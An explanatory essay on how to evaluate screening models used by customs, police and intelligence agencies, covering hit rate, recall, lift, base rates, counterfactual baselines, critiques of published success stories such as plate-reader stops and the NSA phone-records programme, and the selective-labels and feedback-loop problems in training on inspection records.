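# Success Stories and Counterfactual Evaluation of Deployed Screening Models

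## What a screening model does and how its results are counted

Customs services, police forces, tax offices and benefit agencies handle more cases than their staff can check. Many of them use a screening model to choose which people, vehicles, claims or shipments an officer will inspect. The model may be a set of rules written by officials, a numerical score, or a statistical model that learns patterns from records of past inspections.

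Agencies often defend screening models by citing catches, such as drugs found in a container or a wanted man found in a car. A catch is good evidence that the model can pick out a guilty case, but it doesn't show how many innocent people the model stopped, how many violations it missed, or what officers would have found without it. Answering those questions requires counts, and agencies and researchers often use the same word for different fractions, so the terms need to be defined first.

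### From the stream of cases to the recorded result

In customs, for example, an importer files a declaration that gives the goods, their value, their origin and the companies involved. According to the IMF's *Developing a Risk-Based Compliance Improvement Plan for Customs Administrations*, customs administrations generally analyse these variables, together with the parties' past compliance, to produce a risk profile. The profile determines whether the shipment goes to a red, yellow or green channel. According to guidance on world trade rules from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, goods in the green channel are released faster, and goods in the red channel may be physically inspected.

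GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2012), an audit for the US Congress, describes the Automated Targeting System, which American customs officers use to score every sea shipment bound for the United States. Its rules check, for example, whether the importer matches a list of known terrorists or an address was left blank. Each rule has a weight, and the system adds up the weights of the rules that find a risk factor, then uses cut-offs to sort the totals into low, medium and high risk. Officers must review the data on every medium-risk and high-risk shipment, and must hold the high-risk ones for examination unless further research clears them. An examination usually means an X-ray or gamma-ray image of the container, with a physical search if the image looks wrong.

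A trained model replaces the hand-set weights with learned ones, and often replaces the cut-off with a ranking. *GraphFC* (2023), a study of customs fraud detection, uses a model to predict whether each declaration is fraudulent and how much revenue is at stake. Customs then sorts the whole list and inspects from the top until the inspectors run out of time.

A traffic stop goes through the same steps in a few seconds. Suppose a roadside camera reads number plates, and software compares each plate with a watch list or scores the car's recent journeys. If the score is above a threshold, the software sends an alert, or flag, to a patrol car. An officer decides whether to stop the driver, then whether to search the car, and afterwards records what turned up. The threshold must be set in advance because the patrol has to decide before the car is gone, whereas customs can collect a day's declarations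 and pick those with the highest scores.

In both examples, a person decides whether a flag leads to an inspection. Officers at the six American targeting units that GAO visited treated the score as a starting point and decided after doing their own research. They could also choose to inspect low-risk shipments, and every unit examined some containers regardless of risk, such as every seventh one off a ship. An agency's catches therefore come from a mix of model scores, officers' judgment and routine checks. The agency doesn't learn what was in a container or car boot that nobody opens, which is called the selective labels problem.

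The recorded result is also less reliable than it looks, because agencies differ on what counts as a hit. A hit is an inspected case in which the officer found a violation, but agencies define that differently. The British Transport Police's *Stop and Search Quarterly Report 2025 October* covers 2,978 searches. Officers found an object in 48% of them and made an arrest in 11.3%, while 67.5% ended in no further action. The success rate was therefore 48%, 32.5% or 11.3%, depending on whether success means finding an object, taking any further action or making an arrest. In at least 465 searches, officers found an object but took no further action.

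Arrest records do not always show whether officers found what they were searching for. Police in England and Wales carried out 528,582 searches in the year to March 2025, and 14.9% led to an arrest, according to the Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2025). But some forces automatically enter the reason for the search as the reason for the arrest. American customs officials had never found a terrorist weapon in a container, so they measured their system against shipments with materials or behaviour that resembled what they expected of a terrorist threat.

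### The four-cell table

To set these difficulties aside, assume that officers inspect every case the model flags and no others, and that every inspection correctly shows whether the case is a violation. A customs office receives 1,000,000 declarations, of which 10,000 break the law, and has the staff to inspect 50,000. Its model flags 50,000 declarations, and 2,000 of those are violations. Every declaration then belongs in one of four cells.

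| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected | 2,000 (hits) | 48,000 (false positives) | 50,000 |
| Not inspected | 8,000 (missed violations) | 942,000 (rightly left alone) | 950,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases, inspected or not, that are violations, here 10,000 out of 1,000,000 (1%). The hit rate, which machine-learning researchers call precision, is the share of inspected cases that are violations, here 2,000 out of 50,000 (4%). Recall is the share of all violations that the inspections catch, here 2,000 out of 10,000 (20%). A false positive is a flagged case with no violation. Here there are 48,000 false positives, each of which delayed the goods of an importer who had done nothing wrong.

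Lift is the hit rate among flagged cases divided by the hit rate among randomly chosen cases, which is the base rate. The model's lift is therefore 4% divided by 1%, or 4. Fraud researchers often report lift only for the cases with the highest scores. *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (2020), for example, uses "top decile lift", which is the lift among the highest-scoring tenth of claims. A random model has a lift of 1 on either measure.

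Hit rate and recall share a numerator, and people often confuse them. An official who says the model "catches 4%" might mean that 4% of inspections succeed or that 4% of smugglers get caught. False positives can also be reported as a share of two different totals. The 48,000 here are 96% of all inspections but 4.8% of all honest importers. Both percentages are correct, but the standard statistical term "false positive rate" refers to the second.

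### The worked example, and a model that does nothing

Random selection is the natural baseline. If the office drew its 50,000 declarations by lottery, it would expect 1% of them to be violations, or 500 hits. Chance would usually move that count by no more than about 45 in either direction.

| | Model | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Hits | 2,000 | 500 |
| False positives | 48,000 | 49,500 |
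| Hit rate | 4% | 1% |
| Recall | 20% | 5% |
| Lift | 4 | 1 |
| Incremental hits over random choice | 1,500 | 0 |

Incremental hits are the hits beyond those that another selection method would have produced with the same number of inspections. Of the model's 2,000 hits, 1,500 are incremental, since a lottery would have produced the other 500. Each incremental hit replaces a false positive, so the model also spares 1,500 honest importers an inspection. The gain for honest importers is real but small, because inspectors still stop 48,000 of them, compared with 49,500 under the lottery.

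Suppose the office buys a model whose scores have no connection to fraud. Its picks are effectively random, so it finds about 500 violations. If the million declarations are a year's traffic, the press office can announce nearly ten true stories a week, each with a photograph and a seizure value. A model that did half as well as chance would still find 250 violations. Readers can't tell either model from the good one by its individual catches, however many there are, because the stories leave out the 50,000 inspections and the 500 violations that random selection would have found.

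### How lift, recall and inspection capacity fit together

A simple identity connects the measures: recall = lift × share of cases inspected. Write N for all cases, V for violations, n for inspections and h for hits. Then

lift = (h / n) ÷ (V / N) = (h / V) × (N / n)

lift × (n / N) = h / V = recall

In the example, a lift of 4 times a 5% inspection share gives a recall of 20%. With a lift of 1, recall equals the share inspected, so an office that checks 5% of declarations at random expects to catch 5% of the fraud. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021), a mathematical treatment of fraud detection, states this result as a theorem, in which the detection rate under random sampling is a linear function of capacity.

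The identity explains how an agency can have an excellent hit rate and still miss nearly all violations. In 2024, EU customs officers carried out 392,529 interventions to check whether products met EU rules, and suspended the product in 64% of them, according to Agence Europe's *European customs overwhelmed by unprecedented influx of small, non-compliant parcels*. But by 2025 officers were checking only one in every 15,385 items, out of almost six billion, according to European Commission figures cited in Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU customs*. At that rate, even a lift of 100 would give a recall of about 0.65%.

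It also allows a rough check on the American cargo system. Customs officials found that, in the year from summer 2011, the system had scored as high risk 6.3% of the examined shipments that turned up a potential threat and 3.6% of those that turned out clean. If we treat the examined shipments as the whole stream and a high-risk score as the flag, recall is 6.3% and the flagged share is at least 3.6%, so lift is at most 1.75. This is a weak result, though officers had chosen most of those shipments for examination themselves, and the "threats" were the stand-ins described above. The figures are old and don't show how the system performs today.

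Moving the threshold usually raises either lift or recall and lowers the other. A strict threshold flags only the most suspicious cases, so the hit rate is higher but more violators get through. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and a lie-detector test more accurate than any real one, with two possible thresholds. The last three rows below are calculated from the report's counts.

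| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who fail the test | 1,606 | 41 |
| Spies among them | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees among them | 1,598 | 39 |
| Hit rate | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |
| Lift | 5 | 49 |

The test is equally accurate in both columns. A vendor could truthfully advertise that it catches 80% of spies, or that its flags are 49 times better than chance, but no single threshold achieves both. Moving from the strict setting to the sensitive one means investigating 1,565 more people to find 6 more spies, about one in 260. An agency considering more inspections should look at that marginal rate rather than either column's average. Police see the same pattern. In *Record stop and search find rate helps Met remove thousands of weapons*, a press release about a 36% find rate in July 2026, London's Metropolitan Police acknowledged that higher search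 volumes had often gone with lower detection rates in the past.

### When violations are very rare

Some screens are meant to detect something that almost nobody does. Suppose 10 people in 1,000,000 are carrying a bomb, and a test is right 99% of the time for both bomb carriers and everyone else. On average, it flags 9.9 of the 10 carriers and 1% of the other 999,990 people, which is about 10,000. About 10 of the roughly 10,010 flags are therefore correct, or roughly one in a thousand.

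The test itself works well. Its recall is 99% and its lift is about 99, since 10,010 random searches would find a bomber only about one time in ten. But innocent people outnumber bombers 100,000 to one, so a 1% error rate among the innocent produces far more false flags than correct ones. For half the flags to be correct, that error rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000. Accuracy, the share of all cases the test classifies correctly, is not a useful measure here, because a machine that never flagged anyone would be right 99.999% of the time.

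The National Research Council committee measured this burden with a false positive index, the number of false positives for each guilty person a test correctly identifies. The index depends on the test's accuracy, the threshold and the base rate, and the committee found the base rate to be by far the most important. It compared one fairly accurate test in two settings, with the threshold set to catch half of the guilty. Among criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, a person who fails the test is guilty 81% of the time. Among employees, 1 in 1,000 of whom is guilty, the figure is 0.4%. Yet lift is higher among the employees, at about 4, than among the suspects, at about 1.6. High lift is easier to get where violations are rare, so a lift figure means little to the people under inspection without the base rate.

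### Compared with what?

A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same cases if they had been selected another way, or not selected at all. Lift and incremental hits use one counterfactual, random inspection. Two others also matter for a screening model, and the same 2,000 hits can count as a success against one counterfactual and a failure against another.

Comparing a model's results with those of random inspection shows whether its scores carry any information about who is breaking the law. Random inspection can also reveal the base rate, which inspecting only suspicious cases cannot. UNCTAD notes that world trade rules allow customs services to inspect some consignments at random. In 2004 GAO criticised American customs for not fully setting up random container examinations to test its targeting. Two years later American customs had a "relative performance factor", which measured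 how much better or worse its system did than random selection.

Few agencies would replace a model with random selection, however. Before the software, officers chose cases using experience, tip-offs or older rules, and they probably did better than chance. An agency deciding whether to adopt a model needs to compare it with that existing method. If the customs officers in the example would have had a 3% hit rate without the model, they would have found 1,500 violations, so the model adds 500 rather than the 1,500 it adds over random selection. If their hit rate would have been 5%, the model finds 500 fewer violations a year, even though its lift is still 4.

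American customs did not make this comparison when it updated its cargo screening rules in early 2011. It drew up five candidate versions and calculated how many shipments each would mark as high risk, which helped managers estimate workload. But it could not show GAO any evidence that the version it chose was more effective than the main alternative or the version it replaced. The old rules had scored about 20% of the threats found in examinations as high risk, and the new rules generally scored under 10%. Because the agency had changed its assessment method, these figures don't show whether the new rules were less effective.

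Comparing the screen with no inspection at all shows whether it is worth having. All 2,000 hits count in the model's favour, as do any violations that people decided against for fear of inspection (deterrence). The inspectors' wages and the 48,000 delayed shipments, or 24 per hit, count against it. Whether the screen is worthwhile depends on what the hits are. Delaying 24 containers seems reasonable to catch a shipment of explosives, but excessive to catch a slightly undervalued box of shoes. The National Research Council committee insisted on this comparison for lie detectors. It argued that a technique can beat guesswork and still do more harm than good as a screen. The harms it listed included suspicion of innocent employees, the loss of good staff who leave or never apply, and a false sense of security that leads an agency to relax its other precautions.

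## Success stories that agencies and vendors publish

In November 2023 Alejandro Mayorkas, then the US secretary of homeland security, told a Washington audience that customs officers were using AI to spot unusual travel patterns among vehicles crossing the border. He said the system had taken 1.4 seconds to identify an anomaly in a truck that "ended up having about 75 kilograms of narcotics in it". The quotation appears in the Washington Examiner's *Mayorkas* (2023) and in GovCIO Media's *DHS Sees AI as Key for Fighting Drug, Border Crimes*.

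Mayorkas gave the time, the weight and the kind of clue, but he didn't say in either account how many other vehicles the system flagged, how many of them officers searched, or how many searches found nothing. He also didn't say whether officers would have searched this truck anyway because of a drug dog, an X-ray or a nervous driver. The type of drug is also uncertain, since he said "narcotics" and the Examiner's headline used the word "fentanyl".

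The 1.4 seconds tell us how fast the computer ran, but a system that flagged every truck would be just as fast.

Seizure totals don't measure how much the software added, because they include everything officers found by any method. According to the Washington Examiner, the customs agency seized 27,023 pounds of fentanyl at the border in fiscal 2023, nearly 90% of it at official crossings. If the truck's whole load was fentanyl, it made up about 0.6% of that total.

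Another claim in the GovCIO Media article is better evidence, although it isn't about screening. Investigators used AI to enhance old images of child abuse and identified more than 300 previously unknown victims. Ordinary methods had already failed on those images, which gives a rough comparison, but a new team working through the old files might have solved some of the cases without new software.

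### Licence plates and travel patterns

Much more is known about a programme run by the Border Patrol, which belongs to the same agency as the customs officers in Mayorkas's story. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes a network of cameras that record number plates across much of the United States. An algorithm flags vehicles according to where they came from, where they were going and which route they took. Agents have treated back roads, rental cars and short trips to the border region as suspicious. They can ask local police to stop the car, and the police look for a traffic offence to justify the stop. Officers call these "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops because the offence hides the real reason.

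A former official who had worked on the programme in California told the reporters that it found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. Another former official, from a different part of the Border Patrol, said they knew of no successful interdictions (seizures or arrests on the road) based solely on plate patterns.

Both men could be right. The 85% may describe only the cars that an experienced agent chose to pursue after checking other information, while the second official was talking about plate patterns alone. The first official also didn't say what the 85% was a percentage of. If the algorithm flags 1,000 cars, the agent picks 40 of them, and police search 20 and find something in 17, the success rate is 85% of searches, 42.5% of the agent's picks, or 1.7% of the algorithm's flags, and only the last figure describes the algorithm.

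Tau and Burke could not establish how many drivers the programme had led police to stop, and the agency's own auditors might struggle to do so too. Former officials said the Border Patrol tried to keep the programme out of court documents and police reports, and proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details. One sheriff's deputy testified that he typically writes "subsequent to prior knowledge" in a report when a stop began with a tip from another agency. Nobody can calculate the flag's hit rate from stop records that don't mention the flag.

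Concealment can also hide successes. Reason's *Was It a Coincidental Traffic Stop or AI-Powered Surveillance?* (2026) covers Seth Ferranti, whom sheriff's deputies stopped in Nebraska in November 2024. The deputies said that his pickup had drifted onto the hard shoulder and that they smelled cannabis, and they found more than 400 pounds of it. At trial, his lawyers argued that plate-reader data was the real reason for the stop. If they were right, the official record credits the deputies' observations for a seizure that resulted from plate-reader data.

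Other stops may leave almost no trace. *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over* (Stanley, 2026), an American Civil Liberties Union article, describes how an officer stopped Grace Knowles on a road trip in September 2025, supposedly for staying too long in the left lane. He told her that a scan of her plate had shown suspicious travel patterns. He had doubted that she had been in New Orleans because his system had no record of her there, and he relaxed when she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. He also told her about people his team had caught carrying large sums of money. Knowles's stop was a false positive, but if the officer recorded it at all, he may have recorded it as a lane violation.

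According to 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, some Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity as well as number plates, then pass names to local police, who pull over people not suspected of any specific crime. This makes the old claims even less informative, because an 85% success rate for plate patterns in California, even if accurate, would not tell us how well a system that also uses financial data works somewhere else.

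### The Schott case

On 16 March 2022 Alek Schott was driving home to Houston after a night away on business. According to Tau and Burke, federal agents knew that he had stayed at a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border and had met a female colleague there in the morning. Joel Babb, a sheriff's deputy in Bexar County, Texas, pulled him over at the Border Patrol's request.

According to the Institute for Justice's *Lawsuit* (2023), a press release from the law firm that represented Schott, Babb said Schott had drifted out of his lane, but Schott's dashboard camera showed that he hadn't. Babb questioned him and called for a drug dog. The handler said the dog had detected drugs, and deputies emptied every bag in the truck. They found food wrappers, clothes, work gear and child car seats. Babb told Schott that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

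Taken literally, that is a hit rate of 10%, far below the former agent's 85%. But Babb made the remark offhand to a man he had just searched without finding anything, and it seems to cover his searches in general, not only those that began with a Border Patrol tip. Even a 10% hit rate could be impressive. If one car in 1,000 on that road carried drugs, it would be a lift of 100. The statewide figures don't settle the matter either. Texas police made 7,191,167 stops in 2022 and searched the vehicle or driver in 379,680 of them, about one in 19. The Institute for Justice says only that police found contraband "substantially less than half of the time".

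On 28 September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County liable over a traffic stop of Schott. The verdict centred on evidence that Schott had committed no traffic violation and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom, according to *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026). According to a headline that Stanley links to, Schott won $76, one dollar for each minute in the title of Fox's (2026) commentary, *Seventy-Six Minutes and a Dog That Creates Probable Cause*.

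The verdict concerned the legality of the stop, not the accuracy of the algorithm. As the Institute for Justice explained in *Texas Driver Sues to Put the Brakes On Unreasonable Searches and Seizures* (2023), American police may use a traffic violation as an opportunity to investigate something else, but they need a basis for believing that the violation happened. A stop for an invented violation would be unlawful even if the algorithm were right 85% of the time.

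Schott's experience is also an anecdote, with the same weakness as the story of the truck. One empty search shows that the system makes mistakes, but not how often. Schott told the Associated Press that he assumed there were a thousand people like him for every one who sued, but that figure is a guess. Stanley reports a more useful claim from Schott's lawyers, that the county had put thousands of other drivers through the same routine. If so, the county could count how many of those stops found anything.

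### Fifty-four successes, checked one by one

Outsiders rarely get to check a whole list of success stories, but they did after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about its surveillance. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, showing who called whom, when and for how long. An analyst would start with a number linked to terrorism and retrieve its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. The NSA then passed numbers of interest to the FBI. Like a screening model, the program picked a few numbers for investigation out of a vast pool, though it wasn't strictly one because each search began with a known suspect.

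In response to the leaks, the intelligence agencies drew up a list of 54 counterterrorism events in which surveillance had "contributed to a success story". Some politicians described these as 54 thwarted plots. The list covered both the phone records programme and a separate one, under Section 702 of another law, that collects the emails and calls of foreigners abroad. Only 12 of the 54 involved the phone records.

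The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government agency with access to classified files, examined all 12 cases. It asked what the phone records had contributed to each case and whether investigators could have got similar results with narrower requests. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) sorts the cases by the kind of help the records gave. One case can appear in several rows.

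| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped investigators set priorities in an urgent case | 4 |
| Helped identify an unknown suspect | 1 (arguably) |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the US | 0 |
| Directly contributed to discovering a plot | 0 |
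| Directly contributed to disrupting a plot | 0 |

The best-known case was a 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered it by reading emails that Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, had sent to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The FBI identified Zazi and followed him to New York, where he learned that he was under surveillance and abandoned the plan. The phone records' only concrete contribution was a previously unknown phone number for one of his accomplices, whom the FBI already knew about from other sources.

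In two similar cases, investigators had identified the suspects by other methods before the NSA searched the phone records. One case involved an early-stage plot against the New York Stock Exchange, and the other involved David Headley, who helped plan the 2008 Mumbai attacks. The phone numbers that the NSA sent to the FBI matched what the FBI had found independently.

The strongest case was Basaaly Moalin's, in San Diego. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that his number was indirectly connected to a number in Somalia linked to al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group. The FBI reopened an old investigation of Moalin, and in 2013 a court convicted him and three others of sending the group money. The Board accepted that the NSA's tip had prompted the investigation. But the FBI already had his number in other open cases and might have noticed it without the tip. The NSA had also started from one known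 Somali number, so a request for that number's records might have been enough to show the connection.

The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. A paper in the record of the Senate Judiciary Committee examined the subway plot and one of the 9/11 hijackers, and found neither example compelling.

Another kind of success story describes what the programme would have done if it had existed earlier. The hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in early 2000. The NSA listened to the calls but did not know where he was calling from. Officials argued that a database of all American calls would have located him. The Board replied that the NSA already knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked phone companies for records of calls to it. The CIA also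 knew that al-Mihdhar had a US visa and did not tell the FBI.

The Board's members had to judge what investigators would otherwise have discovered, and they could be wrong about any one case. They acknowledged that intelligence work is cumulative, so a tool can help without providing the decisive clue. But the agencies chose the 12 examples themselves and had every reason to choose their best ones. Only one of the 12 arguably identified a new suspect, and the cases the agencies left out are unlikely to be stronger.

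Later evidence supports this. In a later report, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board said that the programme that replaced this one had produced only 15 intelligence reports and had given the FBI unique information only twice. According to SecurityWeek's *NSA Surveillance Led to 100 Arrests*, however, the Board largely endorsed the Section 702 programme, and its rough count was well over 100 arrests for terrorism-related offences. The 54 cases therefore combined a programme with substantial results and one with almost none, which made the second look as good as the first.

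### Faults that recur

The truck story and the 85% claim both lack a denominator, which is the number of flags or searches. The other common faults can mislead readers even when an agency publishes complete counts.

One problem with these stories is that they can credit a tool with seizures officers would have made anyway. This can happen without dishonesty, because several tools often contribute to the same seizure. Suppose officers seize drugs from 100 trucks in a year. The dog unit worked on 60 of them, the X-ray team worked on 70, and the targeting software had flagged 50. All three counts can be accurate, but they add up to 180. To work out what the software added, the agency would need to know how many of the 50 flagged trucks the dogs, X-rays and officers would have missed without it.

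Agencies also count lesser offences as though they were the threat that justified the programme. Moalin sent money abroad, and neither he nor his associates faced charges of planning an attack. American airport officers trained to spot terrorists by their behaviour made arrests for immigration offences. Some arrests don't even lead to charges. In February 2025 police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, a delivery driver, at the Border Patrol's request because his truck might contain contraband. Tau and Burke report that the search found none, but that an officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the money came from customers who usually paid in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually dropped their attempt to keep the money and the truck. An agency would record this stop as a success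 if it counted arrests, but as a failure if it counted convictions or contraband.

Before-and-after comparisons are misleading for another reason. The amount an agency seizes depends on how much smuggling there is as well as on how well it searches:

seizures = recall × number of smuggled loads

Suppose seizures rise from 100 to 150 loads in the year after an agency installs new software. If smugglers sent 500 loads in both years, recall rose from 20% to 30%, and the software may be the reason. If they sent 500 loads in the first year and 1,000 in the second, recall fell from 20% to 15%. The seizure figures are the same in both cases. Extra inspectors could also have produced the increase in seizures.

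Crime figures have the same problem, because crime rises and falls for many reasons. In September 2026 Christopher Ingraham of the Institute for Justice accused Flock, a company that sells plate readers to police, of trying to take credit for the drop in crime after the pandemic. Vendors of crime-prediction software have also claimed credit for falls in crime. If crime fell by 10% both in towns with Flock's cameras and in similar towns without them, the best estimate of the cameras' effect would be zero, even though every town with cameras could report a fall. Timing can also make a product look effective, because a town is most likely to buy one after an unusually bad year, and the next year will probably be better whether or not the product works.

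### When the agencies' replies hold

Defenders of these programmes can answer that a success story is meant as proof that screening can work, not as a statistic. Such proof has some value, because one genuine case refutes the claim that travel patterns can never reveal a smuggler, provided that the flag led to the search.

How strongly a success story supports a screening system depends on how likely the success would have been if the system were useless. In the customs example, even the model with no skill made many catches, so a catch is no evidence of skill. In the bomb example, the working test would be about ten times as likely to find a bomber as the same number of random searches, so finding one is evidence that the test works. A drug seizure at a busy border crossing is much weaker evidence, because officers there regularly find drugs by other means. A single success is strong evidence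 if chance would rarely have produced it, but we can't judge that without knowing how many searches the agency made.

The customs agency mostly answers questions about the plate readers by citing a need for secrecy. It told the Associated Press that it does not discuss specific uses "for national security reasons", and it argued in Texas that releasing records would help people avoid detection. This is a good reason to withhold camera locations, the patterns that trigger a flag and the threshold for a stop, but a poor reason to withhold annual national totals of flags, stops, searches and finds, which wouldn't help a smuggler choose a route. The agency allowed GAO's 2012 audit to include the share of threatening sea shipments that the agency's cargo system had scored as high risk.

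An agency can show sensitive totals to a reviewer with security clearance. The Board saw classified material on the phone-records programme and published its counts without revealing how analysts chose their targets. This works only if the agency keeps proper records, so the practice of leaving tips out of police reports undermines such reviews.

The last reply is that one catch may justify many fruitless searches, which is true if the catch matters enough and the searches do little harm. If every fruitless stop took the 76 minutes in Fox's title, police would take about 11 hours of innocent drivers' time for each hit at Babb's success rate of one in ten, and about 13 minutes at the former agent's 85%. As with the delayed containers, whether 11 hours is too much depends on what the police find, and only incremental hits should count.

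Some officials took this argument further for the phone records, saying that the programme was worth keeping even if it had not yet stopped an attack, like a burglar alarm or fire insurance. The analogy is fair for a threat that has not yet appeared, since an alarm should stay silent when there are no burglars. But the Board pointed out that the programme had given no warning of three attempted attacks, on the New York subway, a Christmas Day flight and Times Square. A list of catches can neither support nor refute the separate argument that the programme deters attacks.

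## Selective labels: why inspection records cannot grade the model that chose them

An agency's inspection records are much better evidence about a screening model than success stories, which leave out the searches that found nothing. The records list every inspection and its result, so an analyst can count the empty searches and check whether officers found more in the cases that the model scored highly. But the records cover only the cases that someone chose to inspect, and that choice can make a model look better or worse than it is.

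Lakkaraju and four colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In machine learning, a label is the true answer for a case, such as whether a shipment broke the law. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which answers anyone learns. Medical statisticians already knew a closely related problem as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes and explains that estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong when doctors confirm the disease only in patients they picked for a definitive test.

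### What the files leave out

Four symbols are enough to state the problem for a customs office.

- X stands for the recorded features, such as origin, declared value and the importer's past offences.
- U stands for cues that an officer notices and nobody records, such as fresh paint on a container or a nervous driver.
- D is 1 if an officer inspects the shipment and 0 if not.
- Y is 1 if the shipment breaks the law and 0 if not. The office learns Y only when D is 1.

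The office wants to know P(Y=1 | X), the share of violations among all shipments with the same recorded features. Its files contain only P(Y=1 | X, D=1), the share among those that officers opened. The two would match if officers chose at random among shipments with the same X, but officers also use U.

Suppose 1,000 shipments have identical records. Officers inspect the 200 that look odd and find 60 violations. The other 800 hold 40 violations that nobody finds. The files show a rate of 30%, and the true rate is 10%:

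P(Y=1 | X) = P(D=1 | X) × P(Y=1 | X, D=1) + P(D=0 | X) × P(Y=1 | X, D=0)

10% = 20% × 30% + 80% × 5%

The office knows every number on the right except the 5%.

A model trained on these files will give all 1,000 shipments a score of about 30%, because its inputs include X but not U. Suppose there is also a second kind of shipment, 15% of which are violations. Officers have no useful cues for this kind, so they pick which ones to inspect by lottery, and the files correctly show 15%. The model therefore scores the first kind twice as high as the second, although the second is the better target. An office with the staff for 1,000 inspections would find 100 violations if it followed the model and 150 if it inspected the second kind.

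The office could keep U out of the decision by letting the model alone choose what to open. Shipments with the same X would then all fall on the same side of the threshold, so no hidden difference could separate the inspected ones from the rest. But the office would learn nothing about the kinds of shipment that scored below the threshold. This violates positivity, the condition that every kind of case has some chance of inspection. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that positivity rarely holds under selective labels, because experts decide the easy cases the same way nearly every time. The standard correction for a skewed sample gives extra weight to the kinds of case that officers rarely inspect, but it can't give weight to a kind they never inspect, and it fails if U matters.

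### Bail is the mirror image

Much of the theory comes from bail, where a judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. The court finds out whether a defendant would have skipped the hearing only if the judge releases them. Bail labels therefore cover people judges thought safe, whereas inspection labels cover cases officers thought suspicious, so the bias runs the opposite way and the customs model's 30% is too high. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of judges who never release a young defendant with a gang tattoo. If the files don't mention tattoos, a model will assign every young defendant the risk of those without one, which is too low.

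The two settings also differ in which changes an analyst can test. A court knows what its released defendants did, so it can work out what would have happened if it had jailed more of them. A customs office can work out what it would have missed by opening fewer shipments, but not what it would have found by opening more.

Bail records are also much more complete than customs records. New York City judges released 73.6% of the defendants whom Kleinberg and colleagues studied, so outcomes were missing for about a quarter of the cases. The customs office in the earlier example inspects 5% of its declarations, so outcomes are missing for the other 95%. A method that fills in missing outcomes well for bail can fail in customs for that reason alone.

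The unrecorded information, U, may matter less than the shipment example implies. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to imitate the judges using only the recorded features. Its release decisions were much better than the judges' own, which suggests that whatever the judges noticed beyond the file, such as a defendant's appearance, mostly made their decisions worse. If customs officers' hunches were equally worthless, inspected shipments would be representative of all shipments with the same recorded features, and estimates from the inspection records would be right. But an officer who can smell diesel in a food container has better information than a judge who decides in a few minutes and may be swayed by mood, so we would need to check the New York finding before applying it to ports.

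### When the model's results become its training data

The distortion can grow when an agency retrains a model on the results of the model's own choices. Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this in 2016 with PredPol, a crime forecasting program that Los Angeles and other American cities used to direct patrols. PredPol assumes that each crime temporarily raises the chance of more crime nearby. Lum and Isaac ran it on historical crime records from Oakland, California. To estimate drug crime independently of where police had patrolled, they also built a synthetic population of likely drug users from public health data. When simulated patrols followed the forecasts and the crimes they found were added to the data, the forecasts moved away from the estimated crime rates and the patrols kept returning to the same neighbourhoods.

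*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explained the result with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, red and black. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The balls represent crime records, and the draw represents the forecast. The model assumes that a visiting officer finds crime at the area's true rate, which favours the software.

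If the two areas have the same crime rate, the officer's time should be split evenly between them, but it settles at a random split that depends on the starting balls and early luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the urn eventually sends the officer to the 11% area every day.

That second result describes the very long run. Without early luck, the 11% area would need tens of billions of recorded crimes before it drew 90% of the patrols, so no real city would get there this way. The loop runs faster when the crime rates differ more or when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues included both in a simulation with the Oakland data, giving each record a 1% chance of disappearing per round. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents against the runner-up and against a randomly chosen area with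 few records.

| | Against the runner-up | Against the random area |
|---|---|---|
| Starting records | 609 and 379 | 609 and 7 |
| Estimated drug crimes per day | 3.69 and 2.82 | 3.69 and 2.36 |
| Correct share of patrols for the top area | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Share the urn settled on | 100% | 100% |

Calls from residents reduced the error but did not remove it. When Ensign and colleagues gave residents' reports and police discoveries equal weight, the urn model still settled on the wrong split. Forecasts from PredPol itself varied widely across 300 simulated one-year runs and did not settle at the correct shares.

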